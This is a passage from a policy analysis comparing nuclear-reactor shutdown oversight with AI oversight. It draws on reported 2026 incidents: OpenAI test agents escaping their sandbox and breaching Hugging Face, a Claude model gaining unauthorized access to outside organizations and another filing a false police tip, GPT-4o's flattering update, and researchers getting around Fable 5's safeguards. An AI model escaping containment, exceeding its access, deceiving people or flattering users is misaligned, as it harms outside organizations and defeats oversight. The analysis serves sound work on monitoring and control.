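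The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law, has moved more slowly. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). During tests, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On December 6, day 140, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

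So several officials responded sooner than the hypothetical regulator would have, but by day 140 none had formally decided how serious the incident was. OpenAI had stopped the main model long before then, so a slow decision would have added little danger from that model, just as it adds little when operators have already repaired a faulty pump.

The delay might have mattered more for the models that followed. OpenAI says that some of the agents active on July 19 used a model from the same family as Astra, its next major release, although the later stages of their training differed. It released Astra to the public in mid-November, around day 120. On the NRC's schedule, inspectors would have been presenting their conclusions at about that time, so a regulator judging whether the release was safe would have had no official grade to consult. The timing does not show that Astra had the same fault.

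Starting the clock on July 19 is also generous to OpenAI, because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. On June 27, a security tool alerted them to suspicious activity in the same kind of test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. If the clock had started then, the final grade would be due on March 9, 2027. An internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission even earlier, around May 26, and starting from that date would make the grade due on February 5, 2027. The NRC also has difficulty choosing a start date for faults that come to light gradually.

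### How long misconduct goes unnoticed

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI's response began about a week after the break-in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner and disclosed it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might have been involved until July 20.

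A week is short compared with the 161 days that the Seabrook pump was unavailable, or the 589 days that the Browns Ferry valve may have been broken, but agents can do a lot in that time. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions over a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An agent attacking a network also does harm as it goes, whereas a broken emergency pump is dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong while it is out of service.

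Less dramatic misconduct can go unnoticed for longer. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but a more convincing tip could have misled detectives throughout that time.

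These cases also show that an alert is not enough. OpenAI had warning signs in May and June and accepts that, with hindsight, some could have led it to respond earlier. In early July, its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Similarly, the test at Browns Ferry recorded evidence of a broken valve, but no one recognized it.

These cases are too few to establish a typical detection time, and they include only misconduct that somebody eventually found and a company disclosed. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed AI systems escaping from their test environments. The others may have had no such failures, not noticed them or not disclosed them.

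### How quickly companies and governments have stopped AI

Companies can quickly withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28, which took about a day. It had kept the previous version, so reversing the update was much easier than repairing a pump. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act quickly, because many users disliked the change.

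It took OpenAI longer to shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, even though the public had never used it. The company stopped the tests on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On July 29 it found another version still running. Even the company that made a model can therefore have trouble finding every copy of it.

Companies can also restrict what a model can do or delay new ones. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These steps leave existing products available, so they cost a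 company less than a full withdrawal.

The closest AI equivalent to an immediately effective order came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Amazon researchers found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

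When that failed, the government used its export control powers. At 5:21 p.m. it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

| | Peach Bottom, 1987 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the tip to the order | 7 days | About 1 day |
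| Time to comply | Up to 36 hours | Less than 5 hours |
| Until the government lifted the order | 2 years | 18 days |

The order stopped the model very quickly, but the justification for it was weaker than at Peach Bottom. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company's later tests found several less capable models could discover the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, told Axios that the government had overreacted. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a person familiar with the government's thinking said the company had not taken the problem seriously enough. But the published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view that the researchers had not unlocked any especially dangerous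 ability.

Anthropic still trained a new filter in the 18 days before the government lifted the order. The filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts, although it also blocked more harmless requests. An AI developer can therefore sometimes fix a known fault within weeks, long before the NRC would have finished inspecting a similar case. A long delay gives a company time to remove a danger or to spread it, depending on how responsible the company is.

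The Fable 5 case is an encouraging example of how fast a government can act, but its speed may not be typical. The finding reached the White House partly by chance, and it concerned a new model from a company already in a dispute with the administration. Officials can also choose a milder measure than a shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

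### What the law requires, and by when

AI laws contain some short deadlines, but most apply to the company's report and not to the government's response.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
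| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that sets specific deadlines where its law gives only a vague one. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days after learning that their model was involved.

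These deadlines are longer than the one to eight hours that reactor licensees usually have to report an event to the NRC, but much shorter than the time the NRC takes to assign a color to a finding. They help only with the incidents they cover. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In Europe, legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the attack.

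The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI told the public two days after the July 19 alerts, early enough for all the numbered deadlines except California's 24-hour one. If a law had treated the June 27 alert as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, during the break-in. Only the 72-hour deadline would have given officials a chance to prevent it, and they would still have had to understand the report and act on it.

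None of these laws sets a deadline for officials to decide whether to stop an AI system. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek fines but does not let any state agency switch a model off. The NRC has no such deadline either, but it can rely on technical specifications, which are legally binding limits. AI developers have no comparable set of limits.

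### Harm that outlasts a shutdown

Shutting down a reactor removes most of the danger, although operators must keep cooling the fuel. Stopping an AI service can be just as effective if the harm comes from new answers or actions. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, the excessive flattery stopped. If a model keeps giving users dangerous medical advice, switching it off stops the advice but doesn't help anyone who has already followed it.

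Other kinds of harm continue without the model.

| Harm | What happens when the company switches the model off | What else someone must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to users | The model gives no more of it | Warn people who have already received it |
| Stolen passwords | They still work | Change them |
| Copied private data | Whoever has the copy keeps it | Find and delete every copy, which may be impossible |
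| Hidden access to a computer network | It may remain open | Find it and rebuild the affected systems |
| Copied model weights | The copy can still run | Find and delete every copy, which may be impossible |

The Hugging Face attack involved several of these. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some of its internal data and the credentials for several services. The agents also downloaded private code. Turning off OpenAI's models could not undo any of this, and Hugging Face had to replace the credentials itself.

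The danger also outlasted the agents that caused it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. OpenAI had already taken one compromised system offline in early July and added new protections. A company that switches off a faulty model may therefore also need to search for material the model left elsewhere, because its next model could use it to continue what the first was doing.

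Copied weights are probably the hardest case. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Some companies publish their weights. While Fable 5 was offline in June, people could still use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack on its systems, after Claude models had refused because the records contained real attack commands. This shows a benefit of a model that nobody can withdraw, but a dangerous model would be very hard to stop for the same reason.

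The damage from a delay therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a model is giving bad advice, each extra day adds roughly another day's worth of harm, so halting it on day 200 is still much better than halting it on day 255. A halt does little about stolen weights or data unless it comes before the copying. If a thief copied a model's weights on day 3, an order on day 7 would do no more about that copy than an order on day 255.

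Even the NRC's quickest known order would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. The agents reached the public internet on July 8 and finished the break-in on July 13. If officials had learned of the escape immediately and then taken seven days, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, they would have issued the order on July 15. Only someone inside OpenAI or an automatic safeguard could have stopped the agents in time. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe, but the company did not use it in these tests.

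## What would let an inspector's finding halt an AI system in time?

An inspector's finding could halt an AI system in time if the company had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a stop, or if an official could order one within about a day and hear objections afterwards. No US law sets up either arrangement for AI, although the government improvised an order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, but they cannot make the company stop anything.

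The argument for putting inspectors in AI companies depends on three claims:

1. Inspectors on site would see dangerous problems early.
2. Their findings would reach someone with the power to stop the system.
3. That person would act before serious harm occurred.

All three have to hold in the same case. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, inspectors would succeed in only about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

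### Would inspectors see the problem early?

The record at nuclear reactors gives only modest reason to hope that inspectors would find a problem with an AI system in time. Resident inspectors did not discover the broken valve at Browns Ferry. In 1985, an inspector at Peach Bottom saw an operator who appeared to be asleep, but the NRC learned how common this was only after a tip in 1987.

Tips could matter at AI companies too, and an inspector in the same building would give employees someone to tell. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

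An AI inspector would also have one advantage over a resident inspector at a reactor. A company can record everything its agents do, so the inspector doesn't have to be there at night. But the Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 actions within hours, too many for a person to read as they happened, so software would have to read them first. OpenAI had not used its usual monitoring in those tests, so a routine check, such as confirming every week that the monitoring is switched on, might be one of the most useful things an inspector could do.

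Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed inspectors of this kind in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on each leading AI company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

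Anthropic started working with a team of evaluators from METR in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is at least twice as many people as the NRC stations at a reactor site. But a reactor's equipment changes slowly, while Anthropic has recently released a leading model about every 85 days.

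Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

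METR or a government agency could adopt rules like the NRC's on resident inspectors' personal ties and time at one site. But these rules would probably shrink an already small pool of qualified people, because many AI safety experts know one another.

### Would the finding reach someone who could stop the system?

A resident inspector can send evidence through the regional office to officials who can order a shutdown. METR has no such officials above it. It can report its findings to Anthropic's managers and publish them, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

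Anthropic also has some control over what METR publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

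That reason is plausible given the subject, but the public still has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Redaction would be a smaller obstacle to a halt if inspectors could show a regulator the full evidence. The NRC, for example, keeps the colors of security findings from the public, but its officials know them and can act on them.

For now, the route from an evaluator to the US government is mostly informal. In June, the finding about Fable 5 reached the White House during a call about something else. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently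 winning the race he wants to slow.

The European Commission comes closer to the NRC's position, because it can make a company restrict or withdraw a model. But lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a company's research tests. If the act's research exemption applies, the Commission might have no authority over a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The exemption makes most sense for work that stays in the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents reached systems outside it. Reactor licenses avoid this problem because their conditions also apply during tests. When a pump at Indian Point failed during a test, the license condition applied to it the same morning.

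### Would that person act before serious harm?

At Davis-Besse, NRC officials had the power to stop a reactor and did not use it. OpenAI's staff had more direct control over their tests, but those on duty saw no need to stop after the June 27 alert. An inspector, who would have had no stake in finishing the test, might have judged the alert differently, but this is a guess.

The time available may also be very short. OpenAI's agents completed the break-in five days after reaching the public internet. Amodei worries that by some time between March and September 2027, a similar group of agents could be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can verify this forecast in advance, but if it is even roughly right, an order that takes seven days, as at Peach Bottom, would be much too slow, and the first response would have to come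 from the company or from software.

### Which features of reactor shutdown could AI copy?

| What makes a reactor quick to stop | Closest AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits agreed in advance | Limits that companies set or propose for themselves | No regulator enforces them |
| A duty to report within hours | Legal deadlines, some as short as 24 hours | Many incidents fall outside the laws |
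| Orders first, objections later | The June order against Fable 5 | Officials had to rely on export controls |
| A license that the regulator can suspend | None in the US | Companies need no federal license to run a model |
| A safe state to return to | An earlier version of the model, or no model | Copies elsewhere keep running |

Operating limits would probably be the most useful feature to copy, because they settle when to stop before anyone is under pressure. A limit could require a company to stop a test within an hour if an agent reaches the internet without permission, uses a password nobody gave it, or keeps running after its monitoring has failed. The company could restart the test once it had found and fixed the cause. Engineers could write rules like these now, since software can detect these events and nobody would have to estimate the danger.

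Such a limit might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Around May 26, about 46 days before the break-in began, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. Under a binding limit, the staff would have had to stop that test and explain how the agents had got out. But a limit would be less effective against misconduct that looks like normal work. It would be hard to write one that catches a false tip to the police without also blocking many harmless messages.

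The same limits could improve reporting. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, partly because of how the law defines a critical incident. If companies had to tell a regulator within hours whenever they stopped a system because it reached a limit, they would not have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report.

Licensing would be a much bigger change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments may soon need to approve the largest training runs in advance, audit data centers and require independent evaluations throughout training. A government could then withhold or suspend its approval, as the NRC can with a reactor license. The paper also proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

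*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other research that considers the NRC as a possible model for AI regulation. It describes proposals for monitoring AI through development, testing and deployment, with deep technical expertise inside the regulator. Some researchers propose that private auditors check companies' governance and security, while a public body runs the evaluations most critical to safety. That division might suit METR, whose staff could gather evidence while a government official decided whether to order a halt.

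The review also lists reasons why AI is harder to oversee. Nobody fully understands how the models work inside, technology companies control them, the safety goals can be ambiguous, and much of the information is sensitive. The ambiguous goals may be the most awkward difference for an inspector. A test can show whether an emergency pump does its one job, but an AI model has thousands of uses, and people disagree about what it should do in many of them.

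A safe state is the one feature that AI companies sometimes have in a better form than nuclear plants do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off and, unlike a reactor operator, doesn't have to keep cooling it for days afterward. It may also be able to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This doesn't help if the previous version has the same fault, so an inspector would need to test that version too.

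### How would an official judge the danger?

AI has no accepted equivalent of ΔCDF, the NRC's measure of added danger. The closest current proposals use measures of capability instead.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns of three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

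One problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit based only on loss would have treated them as about equal. It could also push companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

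Even experts who see the same evidence may disagree. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. A numerical scale would not end such arguments, since even numerical estimates can differ widely. After the crane collapse at Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC's first estimate of the chance of core damage was about 80 times the licensee's.

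An official does not always need a measurement to stop something dangerous. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down without one. In a similar AI case, clear evidence that agents had left their test environment and were attacking another company should be enough to order a halt. The lack of a measurement would cause more trouble afterwards, when the regulator had to decide how serious the fault was and what the company must do before restarting.

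### What would a halt cost?

When a reactor shuts down suddenly, customers usually keep their electricity because grid operators hold other power plants in reserve. Businesses that rely on one AI model may have no substitute ready. The June order covered two Claude models, so many customers could presumably switch to another model, but a hospital or a bank might need time to check that the replacement worked.

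Some halts will also turn out to be unnecessary, as the one in June may have been. Officials can tolerate more of these mistakes if each halt is short. Suppose, as an invented example, that stopping a service costs its users and its owner $10 million a day, and that a suspected fault would cause $1 billion of harm if it were real. If the halt would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile when:

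chance that the fault is real > cost of the halt ÷ harm prevented

| Length of halt | Cost | The fault must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $20 million | 2% |
| 14 days | $140 million | 14% |
| 60 days | $600 million | 60% |

Officials could therefore order a two-day halt on fairly weak evidence, if two days were enough to find out whether the danger was real. They would need much better evidence to keep the service off for two months. The figures illustrate why the length of a halt matters, but they could not settle a real case because the estimate of harm would often be little more than a guess.

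The trade-off is very different for internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and stopping them would have delayed some of OpenAI's research. A regulator could reasonably set a much lower bar for halting a test than for withdrawing a public product.

### What Amodei proposes, and his critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading AI company. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined process for these decisions so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

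He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help improve the next one. An agency could extend it substantially. Even a 90-day wait would end 30 days before the NRC's goal for finishing the inspection stage of a serious case, and 165 days before its goal for a final color. That would be enough time for a quick outside investigation like the one METR and Redwood Research did after the July attack, but not for a judgment on the NRC's schedule. The wait restricts only the company's own research, so it would not stop customers from using a faulty model.

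Some critics consider the plan too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. The group's model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and the power to block models, but expects officials to face contested judgments because the science of assessing AI risk is immature.

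David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the plan goes too far. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic".

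Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies. Hosting six evaluators is a minor expense for Anthropic and could be a serious one for a startup. But Amodei's requirement for evaluators applies to frontier companies, so it would affect small custom models only if the law defined "frontier" too broadly. Exempting small models leaves a gap, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

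Capture can also take the form of a regulator worrying too much about a company's finances. The NRC's Inspector General accused the agency of this over Davis-Besse, and the commissioners rejected the accusation. An AI regulator could face similar pressure, especially if a halt threatened a company's share price or a service the government used.

Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability is not enough on its own. Liability could still give companies a reason to heed an inspector, since a company that ignored a written warning would find it harder to claim later that it had taken reasonable care.

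### A quick halt and a slower judgment

The NRC's experience suggests using separate processes for these two decisions. An official could provisionally stop an AI system within hours or days, and a panel would then take months to judge the fault. The times below are illustrative.

| | Provisional halt | Full judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could serious harm happen while we investigate? | What went wrong, how serious was it and who was at fault? |
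| Who decides | The company must act if it crosses an agreed limit. Otherwise, an official on call decides | A panel that includes technical experts |
| Deadline | 1 hour for an agreed limit, 24 hours for the official | 60 days for a preliminary judgment, 120 days for a final one |
| When the company can object | After the halt | Before the final judgment |
| Result | The halt ends after 14 days unless a senior official renews it | Conditions for restarting, a penalty or no action |

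The official would have to keep any halt as narrow as possible, which might mean ending one test, cutting off internet access or bringing back an earlier version of a model. An official who decided against a halt would have to write down why. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had neither a deadline nor specific guidance for deciding whether to order a halt.

If the company kept releasing leading models about 85 days apart, a preliminary judgment within 60 days would usually arrive before the next one. The outside investigation of the July attack took 39 days from the alerts, so 60 days seems achievable for a focused inquiry. A final judgment within 120 days would be harder. In 2024, the NRC averaged 101 days for enforcement cases without a separate investigation, counted from the end of the inspection.

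If this system had existed in June 2026, and an inspector had reported the June 27 alert that day, an official would have had to decide by June 28, 13 days before the break-in began. The final judgment would have been due on October 25, about three weeks before OpenAI released Astra. This assumes the inspector heard about the alert.

The most serious objection is that officials could abuse a power to halt first and explain later. The vague June order against Fable 5 is a reason to worry about this. Written reasons and a 14-day limit would help, but a company could lose important customers in two weeks, and an official determined to punish it could keep renewing the halt. The power would be safer with an independent agency than with the White House. Even then, a 24-hour decision leaves little time for the careful process that Amodei wants.

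Inspectors could also become less effective if every warning might stop work, because employees might hesitate to mention problems or managers might avoid tests that could reveal them. The NRC tries to reduce this reluctance by treating licensees more leniently when they find their own faults. An AI regulator could waive penalties for faults that a company promptly reports, but the halt would still be costly.

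Some researchers would object that the design does too little. It responds only after someone notices a fault, and a company could keep building more capable models whose faults nobody knows how to detect. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That limit would not depend on catching a particular model misbehaving. A regulator could use both approaches, and slowing development would give it more time to finish its judgments.

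Neither half of the design works well once a model's weights are public, since nobody can recall the copies. The full judgment on an open-weight model would have to come before release, and a developer might have to wait 120 days to publish one that turned out to be harmless.
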